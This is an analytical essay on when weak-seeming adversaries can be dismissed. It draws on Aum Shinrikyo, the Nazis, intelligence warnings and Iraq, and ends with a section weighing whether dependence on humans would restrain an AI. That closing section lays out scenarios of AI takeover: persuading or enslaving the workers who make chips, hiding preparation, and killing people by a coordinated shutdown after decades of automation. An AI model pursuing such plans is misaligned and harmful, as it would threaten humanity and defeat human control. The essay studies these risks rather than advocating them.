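Hitler changed his method twice. After 1923 he gave up trying to overthrow the state by force and pursued power through elections. In August and November 1932 he insisted on ruling without coalition partners, but in January 1933 he accepted a cabinet full of conservatives. This second change looked like a retreat, but it got him into office. Ryback's summary of Hitler's turn of fortune, "The man hadn't changed. The circumstances had," is therefore only partly true.

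### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and millions of dollars to spend. Asahara preached that the world was about to end. In 1990 the cult ran candidates for parliament and won almost no votes, after which he decided to hurry the end along. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, describes the results. (Bleek worked on the early stages of a long study by the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, whose team interviewed cult leaders in prison.)

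That spring, members drove trucks around the Tokyo area spraying what they hoped was botulinum toxin, a deadly poison. Their targets included two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religion. Nobody fell ill. The cult already had strong hints that the liquid was harmless, since it had no effect on mice and a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned was not poisoned. In 1993 members tried to spread anthrax from the roof of their building in Kameido, a district of Tokyo. Nobody is known to have caught the disease, and the bacteria later proved to be a strain that vets use to vaccinate animals. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports a member's account that one of the cult's pumps "spouted like a whale". Members also visited an archive in Serbia to look for plans for a machine that would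 cause earthquakes.

Aum then turned to the nerve agent sarin. In June 1994 members released it in the city of Matsumoto, hoping to kill judges hearing a legal dispute involving the cult. The wind shifted and the judges survived, but the gas killed eight people in and around a nearby apartment building. Police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. On March 20, 1995, cult members released sarin on the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000.

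The attempt at Kameido had given officials a chance to find out what the cult was doing. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reports that residents made 118 complaints about a foul smell in a single day, and that a dark, oily fluid collected on the side of the building. Officials asked to look inside, but the cult refused. They collected samples of the fluid and refrigerated them. Scientists did not test a sample for microbes until after November 1999, more than four years after the subway attack, when only one test tube was left. Bleek writes that police took the samples, but Takahashi and colleagues, whose account is more detailed, write that local environmental officials did.

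These officials had some excuse for not testing, since they had no idea that the cult was working on biological weapons and a strange smell almost always has an ordinary explanation. But the authorities already suspected Aum of abducting people, and a laboratory test is cheap, so *C* in the rule for responding was tiny. The test would have shown that the strain was harmless, but also that a group suspected of kidnapping was spraying anthrax bacteria over a residential neighbourhood.

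Police had disrupted the cult's weapons work once before, by accident. In the autumn of 1990 they arrested three of its leaders for fraudulently buying land, without knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on it. Aum's leaders took the arrests to mean that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. They did not revive the biological programme until 1992, so the arrests apparently delayed it by more than a year.

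Danzig's team concluded that even occasional or merely expected police action "highly disrupted" Aum Shinrikyo's work, although the police were remarkably lax overall. Wittes (2011), in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, reprints the team's main conclusions and quotes the columnist David Ignatius, who wrote that police had evidence the cult was producing chemical weapons but could not prosecute because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas.

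By March 1995 police were planning to raid Aum's main compound, and Asahara ordered the subway attack largely to forestall them. The cult had to make its sarin in a hurry, and the sarin's poor quality probably saved many lives. It would have been much safer for police to act in 1990 or 1993, when Aum had no working weapons.

### Two readings of Aum's failures

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, takes the case as evidence that killing large numbers of people with germs is much harder than many had claimed, since Aum failed despite having money, dedicated staff and strong motivation. Bleek largely agrees, and adds that the cult faced so many obstacles that overcoming one would only have brought it to the next. Asahara drew a similar conclusion, deciding that American warnings about bioterrorism must be a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

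Danzig's team put more weight on the cult's persistence, and concluded that failures of this kind may be "less a source of comfort than a warning". At the report's launch, Fox News reported, Danzig said that such groups can seem "almost laughable" when they fail. He compared the danger to Russian roulette, in which several empty chambers are followed by a loaded one. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because as far as anyone can tell, Aum's biological attacks would have kept failing even if the cult had continued them for years. Aum killed people after it turned to chemical weapons.

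The two readings are compatible because Rosenau is mainly judging a kind of weapon and Danzig is judging a group. An observer in 1993 could have correctly predicted that Aum would never manage a biological attack, but would have been wrong to conclude that it would never kill many people. That conclusion would also have overlooked some of the evidence, since cult members had already committed several murders by ordinary means. In 1989 they strangled a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. Bleek argues that getting away with these crimes emboldened them.

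### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that an adversary has a 2% chance of success each time it tries, and that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. The chance that it fails fifty times in a row is 0.98 multiplied by itself fifty times, which is 0.36. It therefore has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If *s* is the chance of success at each attempt and *n* is the number of attempts, the general formula is

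**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − s)^n**

Someone who predicted that every attempt would fail would be right about 49 times in 50, but would probably still see a disaster. The Irish Republican Army made the same point in 1984 when it told the British government that "we only have to be lucky once", after its bomb at a Brighton hotel had killed five people but missed the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher.

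This calculation assumes that the observer already knows *s*. In practice the observer has to estimate it, and past failures are some of the best evidence available. To see how much they show, suppose that the observer begins with no idea of *s* and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. The chance of *k* failures in a row, averaged over all those values, is

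**∫₀¹ (1 − s)^k ds = 1 / (k + 1)**

The chance of ten failures in a row is therefore 1/11, and the chance of twenty is 1/21. Once the first ten attempts have failed, the chance that the next ten will also fail is 1/21 divided by 1/11, which is 11/21, or 52%, leaving a 48% chance of at least one success. Before the first attempt, the same observer would have put the chance of at least one success in ten attempts at 91%. The ten failures should lower the observer's estimate of the danger, but they don't prove that the adversary is harmless.

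A uniform prior is too pessimistic for most real threats, because it gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success. Few people would have believed that of a yoga cult's first germ weapon. The last column of the table shows an observer who begins by expecting about one success in fifty attempts but is unsure of the figure. (Formally, this observer's prior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 49.)

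| Failures so far | Chance of a success in the next ten, uniform prior | Same chance, if the observer expected about 2% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 17% |
| 10 | 48% | 14% |
| 50 | 16% | 9% |
| 100 | 9% | 6% |

Ten failures hardly change the second observer's mind, because this observer expected them. An adversary with a 2% chance of success per attempt will fail ten times in a row 82% of the time, and one with a 0.1% chance will do so 99% of the time. An adversary with a 30% chance will do so less than 3% of the time. A short run of failures is therefore good evidence that an adversary is not competent, but it doesn't show whether the adversary will never succeed or will succeed occasionally. An observer would need to see about 150 failures in a row to rule out a 2% chance at the usual 95% confidence level. Hitler made four serious bids for power before he succeeded in January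 1933.

Whether a 2% success rate is tolerable depends on the loss from a successful attempt and on how many more attempts are coming. Shoplifters who succeed 2% of the time are hardly worth hiring a guard to stop, but a group with the same chance of releasing nerve gas on each attempt clearly justifies a police investigation.

### Why the sums can mislead

Both calculations assume that *s* stays the same from one attempt to the next, and the first also assumes that the observer knows its value. Real attempts often share a flaw, which can make the first calculation greatly overstate the danger. Suppose a method has a 90% chance of being useless and a 10% chance of being sound, and a sound method works 20% of the time. The average chance of success on a single attempt is still 2%, but the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts is only about 10%, not 64%, because a useless method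 fails every time. After ten failures, the chance that the method is sound has fallen from 10% to about 1%, and an observer could reasonably stop worrying about it. Aum's biological weapons seem to fit this description.

Repeated failure stops being reassuring if the adversary changes its method. Ten failures with one weapon are strong evidence about that weapon, some evidence about the people using it, and little evidence about how they will do with another. Similarly, the failed putsch of 1923 was good evidence that Hitler couldn't take power by force, but poor evidence about whether he could take it through elections and backroom deals. *Aptitude for Destruction*, a 2005 study from the research organization RAND, describes both steady improvement, such as better marksmanship, and the adoption of entirely new weapons or tactics as ways in which terrorist groups learn. Adoption of new weapons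 or tactics is harder to predict, because the group may look as inept as ever until it makes the change.

An adversary that is steadily improving can also look harmless at first. Suppose that it has a 1% chance of success on its first attempt and gains one percentage point with each further attempt. It has a 57% chance of failing ten times in a row, and then an 82% chance of at least one success in the next ten attempts. After ten failures, the observer with the uniform prior would have put the chance of such a success at 48%, and one who was sure of a constant 2% chance per attempt would have put it at 18%.

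*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin et al., 2019) examined 170,350 terrorist attacks by 3,178 organizations between 1970 and 2017, along with scientists' grant applications and attempts to build companies. It counted an attack as a success if it killed at least one person. In all three fields, those that eventually succeeded tended to try again at shorter and shorter intervals, while those that never succeeded showed no such pattern. This suggests that an observer should pay attention to the pace of an adversary's attempts as well as their number. But killing one person is much easier than what Aum attempted, and databases built from news reports probably miss many failed attacks, so the study provides little evidence about groups with such difficult aims. Not all groups learn, either. Mueller and Stewart pointed out that the militants Michael Kenney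 studied were slow to do so.

An adversary's chances can also rise because of what other people do. Nothing in the Nazis' record from 1923 to 1932 showed that Papen would want revenge on Schleicher, or that a banker would extend the party's credit. The party's failures even helped bring about its rescue, because conservatives were more willing to deal with Hitler when he looked weak enough to control. Similarly, an AI system that has failed repeatedly can become more capable when its developers replace the model behind it.

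Changes can also work against the adversary, as when targets improve their defences, members lose heart, money runs out or police make arrests. Both of these cases are famous because the failures ended in success, so they don't show how often failing groups eventually succeed. Most groups that fail as badly as Aum did in 1990 probably give up.

Much depends on what happens to the adversary after a failure. A bomber who dies or goes to prison for life after a failed attack can't try again, so the number of attempts stays small. Hitler, by contrast, spent about thirteen months in custody after his failed putsch and began writing *Mein Kampf* there. Aum's attempt to start an anthrax epidemic in Kameido ended when Asahara gave in to angry neighbours and agreed to clean the building and move out.

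## How often dismissal proves wrong, and what false alarms cost

Famous cases such as the Nazis, Aum Shinrikyo and Hamas cannot show how often dismissal goes wrong. Calculating a rate would also require counting the dismissed adversaries that went on to do little harm, and nobody keeps a list of those.

### Which cases people remember

Social scientists call picking cases by how they ended "selecting on the outcome." An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose a government faces 1,000 possible adversaries, of which ten (1%) are dangerous. Its analysts issue warnings about eight (80%) of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 99 (10%) of the 990 harmless ones. About 7.5% of the 107 warnings are correct.

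If the government ignores every warning, ten disasters follow, and two people could draw different conclusions from accurate facts about its record. A historian studying the disasters would find that the government had ignored a warning before eight of them, and might conclude that governments habitually underestimate threats. An auditor reviewing the 107 warnings would find that 99 were false, and might conclude that analysts habitually exaggerate.

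*Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 until he retired in 1950. Every year, he reputedly said, worriers had come to him predicting war, and every year he had told them they were wrong. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He was right about 96% of the time, but his two errors were the world wars.

False alarms are also hard to count, because a warning that works can look like a mistake. Betts cites the historian Avi Shlaim's point that an attacker who loses the advantage of surprise may call off the attack, which makes the analysts who predicted it look foolish. Plots that the authorities stop also leave little impression. An essay on Betts's theory in E-International Relations, a politics website, mentions the plots that American agencies helped to thwart in the years before September 11. One targeted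 airliners flying from Manila, and far fewer people remember it than remember the September 11 attacks.

### What hindsight does to the evidence

Knowing how a case ended also changes how people read the evidence that came before. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), which reports three experiments with Israeli students. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had really happened, but for three of them that sentence was false.

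Students who had not read an outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the average estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using two historical events and two psychotherapy cases. In all of them, reading an outcome made it seem more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading an outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated this the most relevant fact, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it a fairly low score.

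In the second experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high. In the third, he asked students who had been told the outcome to guess the answers of students who hadn't, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. The third result matters most for judging past officials, because it suggests that people who know about a disaster will overestimate how clearly others could have seen it coming.

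Fischhoff acknowledged that nobody can say what the correct probability of a unique event was, and that people may properly learn something from how it turned out. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of his 1975 paper and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found a medium-sized effect. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, though a small effect appeared when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failure has a nearly identical summary and may describe the same data. The bias is probably real, but its size seems to vary a good deal.

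Hindsight can make the warnings seem obvious after an attack and the fear seem silly after a scare has passed. It may also affect what experts remember about their own field. After September 11, the terrorism specialist Bruce Hoffman told Congress that much American planning for mass-casualty attacks had assumed the use of germs or chemicals, and the scholar Andrew Silke wrote of an "obsession" with such weapons among researchers. Stover (2011), a US Air Force major, expected to confirm this in his master's thesis, *CBRN Terrorism Obsession Prior to 9/11*. But when he examined academic research, government policy and the intelligence agencies' priorities, he found concern but no obsession, although some of the rhetoric came close.

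### Why some warnings will always fail

Fischhoff later recalled, in *Judgment and Decision Making*, that Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor had strongly influenced his experiments. Wohlstetter distinguished signals, which are evidence of the coming attack, from noise, which is everything that points elsewhere. According to *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), she found that the United States had plenty of relevant information in 1941 but far more that was irrelevant. Some evidence that later looked like a clear warning of an air raid on Hawaii had been ambiguous at the time, or even inconsistent with a raid.

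History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* notes that there was also good evidence for other targets, including Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines. Earlier alerts had come to nothing and lowered America's guard. Similarly, the few reports that pointed to Soviet missiles in Cuba were buried among more than a thousand others. An official who misses such a report may be careless, but may also face far worse odds than the 7.5% in the example.

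Noise was only part of Wohlstetter's explanation. The foreword to her book *Pearl Harbor* warns of "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". People who watch only for the attack they expect will treat evidence of any other attack as noise.

Betts argues that no reorganization of the intelligence services can prevent such failures. The evidence is ambiguous, analysts hedge, and reforms decay because officials are too busy to keep them up. Leaders also often reject correct estimates. The usual remedies create new problems. Always assuming the worst makes readers stop paying attention, as Kent also warned. If an agency appoints someone to argue against the prevailing view, colleagues can dismiss the objections as just part of that person's job.

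Besides the money spent responding to it, a false alarm can make people less likely to believe the next warning, as happened in Israel in 1973. According to Betts, the Israeli command considered an Arab attack more likely in May than it did in October, but no attack came in May. David Elazar, the chief of staff, had been wrong in May and lost credibility with the intelligence officers, and he could not persuade his colleagues when he was right in October.

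Betts concludes that people have to learn to tolerate some disasters. Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quotes, drew the more practical lesson that since nothing will provide certainty, "our plans must work without it." That is an argument for containing adversaries, because containment doesn't depend on predicting the attack. Betts is surely right that the failure rate can't be brought to zero, but some failures are avoidable and shouldn't be excused, such as when officials left the samples from Aum's building in a refrigerator.

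### What the counts show

In *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, Phillips (2017) found that an average of 52% of groups did not get past their first year. The share ranged from 25% to 74% across the eight largest data sets, which cover 1968 to 2013. The 90% figure comes from the political scientist David Rapoport, who wrote in 1992 that "perhaps as many as 90 percent last less than a year". He was guessing, because no global list of terrorist groups existed yet, but dozens of later studies repeated the figure.

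The range is wide because researchers disagree about what counts as a group. The smaller data sets probably miss obscure groups that soon disappeared, which makes the typical group look more durable than it is. The larger ones may count cells or aliases of other organizations as separate groups that quickly disappeared. Leaving out three of the smaller data sets, including Phillips's own, raises the average to 68%, still well short of 90%.

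Rapoport also wrote that nearly half of the groups that survive the first year are gone by the tenth. Phillips found some support for this, though the figure ranged from 35% to 78% in the four data sets he checked. If half of all groups survive the first year and half of those reach the tenth, about a quarter last a decade, compared with about one in twenty on Rapoport's figures. Someone who relied on Rapoport's figures to predict that a new group would soon collapse would therefore underestimate its chance of lasting ten years about fivefold.

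Even the corrected figure is a poor guide to whether a group can safely be ignored. It measures how long groups last, not how many people they kill, and some groups ended because the police broke them up. Most of the data sets are also built from records of attacks, so they largely omit groups that talked about violence but never carried it out, which would be some of the best evidence for dismissal.

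People who played down the threat of terrorists causing mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons have been right for a long time. After Aum's subway attack and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, several prominent figures predicted such attacks within five or ten years. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, found that none had occurred. Al-Qaeda gave its germ weapons work to a man whose experience was in testing blood and urine, and it never obtained a dangerous strain of anthrax. Islamic State controlled a large city and had plenty of money, but the mustard gas it made in 2015 was poor, and Leitenberg knew of no reported deaths from it. He rated the current threat from all four kinds of weapon as very low.

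Leitenberg had a good explanation for the bad forecasts. Official studies had modelled how a germ weapon would spread in different winds and temperatures, but they assumed that terrorists would have a high-quality weapon and did not examine who could make one. In the terms of the rule for responding, they estimated *L* in great detail and mostly skipped *p*. The scenarios he criticized included some that Richard Danzig, who later led the study of Aum, had proposed in 2003.

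This record strongly supports the sceptics, but it covers only one kind of weapon and about 25 years. Leitenberg himself treated the anthrax letters as an important exception, because the man the FBI held responsible worked in a leading American biodefence laboratory and did not face the obstacles that defeated al-Qaeda.

Peter Bergen's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, published in September 2026 in CTC Sentinel, a journal of the US military academy at West Point, agrees that terrorists have produced only crude weapons because the barriers were so high. Bergen notes that the gunman who attacked an Orlando nightclub in 2016 killed 49 people, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters did. But he thinks AI and synthetic biology may lower the barriers. He cites tests by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism in which 15 of 27 AI models gave information on such weapons beyond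 what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance" with making them or planning an attack.

Bergen adds that the danger feels real rather than like political hype because the warnings come from leaders of the AI industry. That is a weak reason, since those leaders may overrate what their products can do. The test results are better evidence, though getting advice from a model is a long way from making a working weapon. Terrorists' past failures show how hard the task was without such help, so they become less informative as the help improves.

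### Iraq in 2003

The most damaging recent mistake about a weak adversary was to overestimate the threat it posed. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 because its leaders believed that Saddam Hussein had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programmes and might pass weapons to al-Qaeda. Bergen blames the error on false stories from defectors and faulty assumptions by American policymakers. Iraq had no such weapons and no alliance with al-Qaeda. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. The civilian deaths alone were more than 60 times the September 11 death toll.

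The fear that Saddam Hussein would give terrorists weapons of mass destruction had some basis. Iraq had hidden a weapons programme in the 1980s, and Saddam had used chemical weapons. September 11 had just shown the danger of dismissing a threat, and the anthrax letters a few weeks later seemed to show that terrorists already had germ weapons. But for the feared attack to happen, Saddam had to have the weapons, be willing to give them away, and find terrorists able to use them, and all three together were less likely than any one alone. UN inspectors, who had returned to Iraq in November 2002, could also check for weapons without a war. They had found no stockpiles when the invasion cut their work short.

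The war also made the danger worse. Some of Saddam's former officials joined al-Qaeda's new branch in Iraq, which later set off crude chlorine bombs. The explosives killed people but the gas apparently did not, as the sceptics would have expected. Still, the invasion had helped to create the alliance it was meant to prevent, so *e* in the rule was negative.

Bergen also points out that senior Bush administration officials had discounted al-Qaeda before September 11 partly because they were preoccupied with states such as Iraq. The same people therefore made both mistakes within two years, and the first helped to cause the second. They were badly wrong about which threat to worry about, which is hard to attribute to a general tendency to underestimate or exaggerate threats.

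### When a warning is worth acting on

A government that receives mostly false warnings must still decide whether to act on them. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) describes this decision as a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks, which depends on the probability and consequences of each. The invented government with 1,000 adversaries illustrates the trade-off.

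Suppose each warning about an adversary has a 7.5% chance of being real, and intervening costs 100 and averts all the harm the adversary would have done. If a dangerous adversary would cause a loss of 10,000, acting on a warning averts 750 on average (7.5% of 10,000), well above the cost. If the loss would be 1,000, acting averts only 75 on average and is not worth it. Whether to act on equally reliable warnings therefore depends on the size of the possible loss.

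Now suppose the government can also watch an adversary at a cost of 5, and that watching always shows in time whether the adversary is dangerous. The government then has to intervene only against the dangerous ones. The table gives the total harm averted minus total cost, compared with ignoring every adversary.

| Policy | Cost | Net gain if each loss is 1,000 | Net gain if each loss is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
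| Intervene against all 1,000 | 100,000 | −90,000 | 0 |
| Intervene on all 107 warnings | 10,700 | −2,700 | 69,300 |
| Watch the 107, intervene against the 8 | 1,335 | 6,665 | 78,665 |
| Watch all 1,000, intervene against the 10 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 94,000 |

Watching the adversaries that analysts flag is worthwhile in both cases because the government avoids 99 pointless interventions. When the loss is large, watching every adversary is even better because it also covers the two dangerous ones the analysts missed.

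Real surveillance misses some dangerous adversaries. If watching reveals only half of them, watching the 107 still gains about 3,000 when the loss is 1,000. When the loss is 10,000, it gains about 39,000, much less than the government would get by intervening on every warning. At that loss, watching would have to reveal nearly nine in ten dangerous adversaries to be the better choice. Cheap surveillance is therefore much better than doing nothing, but relying on it instead of intervening is risky when the possible loss is large.

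A government that sensibly intervened on all 107 warnings would still be wrong 99 times. Critics could point to the harmless people it had troubled, but nobody could see the eight disasters it had prevented. The calculation also assumes that a mistaken intervention costs only 100, and Iraq shows that this can be far too low.

### Losses that cannot be recovered from

The rule relies on averages, so it suits a government that faces many moderate threats. Such a government will sometimes respond needlessly and sometimes suffer a loss, but over the years the savings can outweigh the losses, and the government can correct its estimates as it goes.

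The average loss is a poor guide when a single loss ends everything. Suppose a bet doubles a gambler's money 99 times out of 100 and otherwise leaves him with nothing. On average it nearly doubles his money, but if he keeps staking everything on it, he has a 63% chance of being ruined within 100 bets. Threats that might destroy a country or wipe out a species are similar, so they justify more precaution than the average loss suggests.

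*L* is also much larger for such losses, because it includes everything that would have come afterwards. If the loss in the example were 10 million, the break-even probability for a response costing 100 would fall to 0.001%. The government should then intervene even against adversaries that no analyst had flagged, because about 0.2% of them are dangerous. Past experience is also less helpful, because nobody can look back on a disaster that left no survivors. The absence of such a disaster from human history is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the absence of ordinary disasters.

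The obvious objection is that any remote danger could then justify any precaution. However small *p* is, a large enough *L* makes *pL* exceed *C*. In an extreme version, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger with no weapon demands a wallet and threatens some unimaginably large harm. If the victim thinks the threat too unlikely to matter, the stranger names a larger harm.

American officials reasoned almost like this after September 11. The CIA had learned that a Pakistani nuclear scientist had met bin Laden and shown him a sketch of how to build a bomb. Bergen says such a sketch is a very long way from building one. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to treat it "as a certainty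 in terms of our response".

Bruce Schneier criticized this kind of worst-case thinking. With a 1% chance of losing 10,000, the rule justifies spending up to 100, not 10,000. A very large *L* can make a 1% chance well worth acting on, but 99% of the time the response will still have incurred costs without being needed.

Expensive responses can also do irreversible harm. Nothing can bring back the people who died in Iraq, and a war meant to prevent a nuclear attack could conceivably provoke one. When a danger is very remote, a drastic response may be at least as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one. A government that spent all its money on one remote danger would also have none left for others, some of which are probably more likely.

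These replies weaken the case for drastic measures such as war against remote dangers much more than the case for watching or modest containment, which take few resources and which a government can usually reverse. They don't settle how small a probability must be before it is reasonable to ignore it altogether, and philosophers have not agreed on this.

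## Whether an AI system would be restrained by its own destruction

No past case shows how likely an AI system is to kill everyone, but some people make a version of the "it will not dare" argument. They think it is very unlikely because AI systems run on machines that people build, power and repair, so a system that killed everyone would soon stop working too.

### The dependence argument

AI Impacts sets the argument out most fully, in its post on "transformative AI". It is a reply to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. People could lose such a conflict, the reply goes, without the AI winning it:

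1. AI systems need electricity from a grid. People run the power stations, replace the countless parts that break, and make the replacements.
2. Chips wear out. GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, last about five to seven years.
3. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. A few firms control each step, and they are scattered around the world.
4. Much of the necessary skill is unwritten. Engineers pick it up through apprenticeship and experience, and other organizations have found it hard to copy.
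5. An AI that killed these people would therefore doom itself, unless it could already do all of their work.

An AI might work out how to do everything for itself, but until it had tried, it would be risking its future on skills it had never used. Good robots would help, but making chips takes skill as well as dexterity. Practising first would risk discovery, because people would find it much easier to notice an AI running its own chip factory than to tell whether it was lying about its goals. The AI could also try to persuade or enslave the skilled workers, but it would need nearly all of them, in many countries, not just a small group chosen for being easy to persuade.

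AI Impacts argues that the fear of AI causing human extinction already assumes an AI would care about its own survival. The usual reason for expecting an AI to kill people is that it has long-term goals and wants resources to pursue them, and a system with long-term goals needs to survive. A system without such goals has less reason to seize anything. This is a good answer to someone who fears a calculating AI, but it doesn't cover an AI that kills by mistake or for some other reason, which is why the post's concession about murder-suicide matters.

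A commenter on the post agrees that an AI would need people for some time, but thinks the interesting question is how long. The commenter adds that the post exaggerates the obstacles because its author never tried to solve them as the AI would. That criticism seems fair. Suppose chips last six years in use and keep well in storage. An AI that inherited all the world's chips and ran a tenth of them at a time would have enough for sixty years, which is a long time to learn to make more. Electricity would be more urgent, since a grid without staff would probably fail quickly, but the AI would need only enough for a fraction of today's data centres.

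The claim that people would notice the practice runs looks even weaker, because companies will probably pay for them. A firm that automates a chip factory or a power station is testing the skills an AI would need, openly and for profit.

An AI that depends on people could still treat them badly, and it could stop needing them. Some people argue more bluntly that AI and humanity live in symbiosis, so an AI would no more wipe out humanity than people would wipe out all plants. They add that any AI suicidal enough to try would have to fight the other AIs as well as the humans. But people depend on chickens and keep billions of them in sheds. They once depended on horses, whose numbers fell steeply when cars did the work better. Uber depended on its drivers while it was trying to develop cars that wouldn't need any. The other AIs' own survival gives them a reason to protect people only as long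 as they need people too.

### What dependence does not rule out

The argument that an AI would be restrained by its own destruction applies to human extinction, but an AI could do terrible harm while keeping people alive. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organization METR, writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while relying on people for key physical tasks. Slave owners depended on the people they enslaved, but this gave those people very little protection.

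An AI might not need force to control people. Stock, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from a 2026 book, imagines an AI that gets people to build power stations, make chips and mine rare earths while convincing them that it was all their own idea. He points out that people are already doing these things. Companies have ample reasons of their own to build data centres, so this isn't evidence of a plot. But an AI that wanted people to make it stronger could simply let them continue.

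Stock, who doesn't believe in doomsday scenarios, also describes how an AI could get rid of people by waiting. For a hundred years it would help them automate factories, transport and homes. Then it would switch itself off everywhere at once. Stock guesses that 95% of people would be dead within months, after which the machines could restart and hunt down the rest. The details are shaky, because power grids break down when left alone for years, and the AI would have to keep its position for a century without anyone replacing it. Still, the story reverses the dependence argument, since people who can't live without an AI system would find it very hard to shut that system down, whatever it did.

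An AI might also act too soon because it overrated its readiness. AI Impacts says that killing everyone before securing its supplies would be an unacceptable risk for the AI, which is true if the AI plans carefully and has accurate beliefs. But Japan's leaders in 1941 knew almost to the month when their oil would run out, and still persuaded themselves to go to war. An AI that made a similar mistake would kill everyone else before the lack of supplies destroyed it.

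### How long AI will need people

AI's dependence on humans protects humanity from extinction only until AI becomes self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems have the physical industry to maintain and copy themselves without any humans. Cotra proposed this milestone in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 because she thought "artificial general intelligence" had become too vague to argue about.

This is a demanding standard. Robots would have to keep the power stations and data centres running. The AIs could at first grow in number by making smaller models, which would let more copies run on existing chips, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the circuits and put up new buildings. Over longer periods they would need substitutes for materials that ran short and defences against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

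An AI would need more than the skills to sustain itself. If people still ran every power station, an AI that knew how to run one might not be able to build and deploy robots in time once the people were gone. Cotra expects AI to become self-sufficient within a couple of years of acquiring the necessary skills, because AI companies and their suppliers will race to automate. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

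The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, thinks self-sufficient AI will take far longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, where he and Cotra compared their forecasts in 2026, he put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, and he saw a 10 to 20% chance that it would never arrive.

Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world take longer to spread than people expect. Six years earlier he had written about Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunches around a university campus at four miles an hour. They worked well, needed no major breakthrough, and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Self-driving cars are similar. By his account, Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and nobody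 could predict how long the remaining cases would take.

Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots already exist but are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is their brains. If so, better AI could quickly make existing bodies useful. Lee sees the bodies as a bigger obstacle. A human hand has many touch sensors and can make very precise movements, whereas dancing may be easier for a robot than picking something up without crushing it. Human bodies also heal and can work for decades. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

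The time it would take to build enough robots depends on how many are needed. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. In ten years they will have made about 10 million, which fits Cotra's view that a reasonably large AI civilization would need millions of bodies. They will not reach the numbers Lee has in mind for replacing human workers until later: 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. These figures assume that the robots last. If each one worked for only a week, fewer than 100,000 would be working at any one time in the tenth year.

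The other big disagreement is about unwritten skill. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on this kind of work because it will be profitable. She also thinks more capable systems could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

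Lee doubts that automating chip factories further would be very profitable. Factories have probably automated most of the routine work already, and replacing the remaining people might save wages without producing many more chips. Cotra replies that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply, so anything that helps to build new factories would be profitable. I think her argument is stronger, but her point about trial and error works best while people are still alive, because an AI that had killed them would have to learn before its existing machines broke down.

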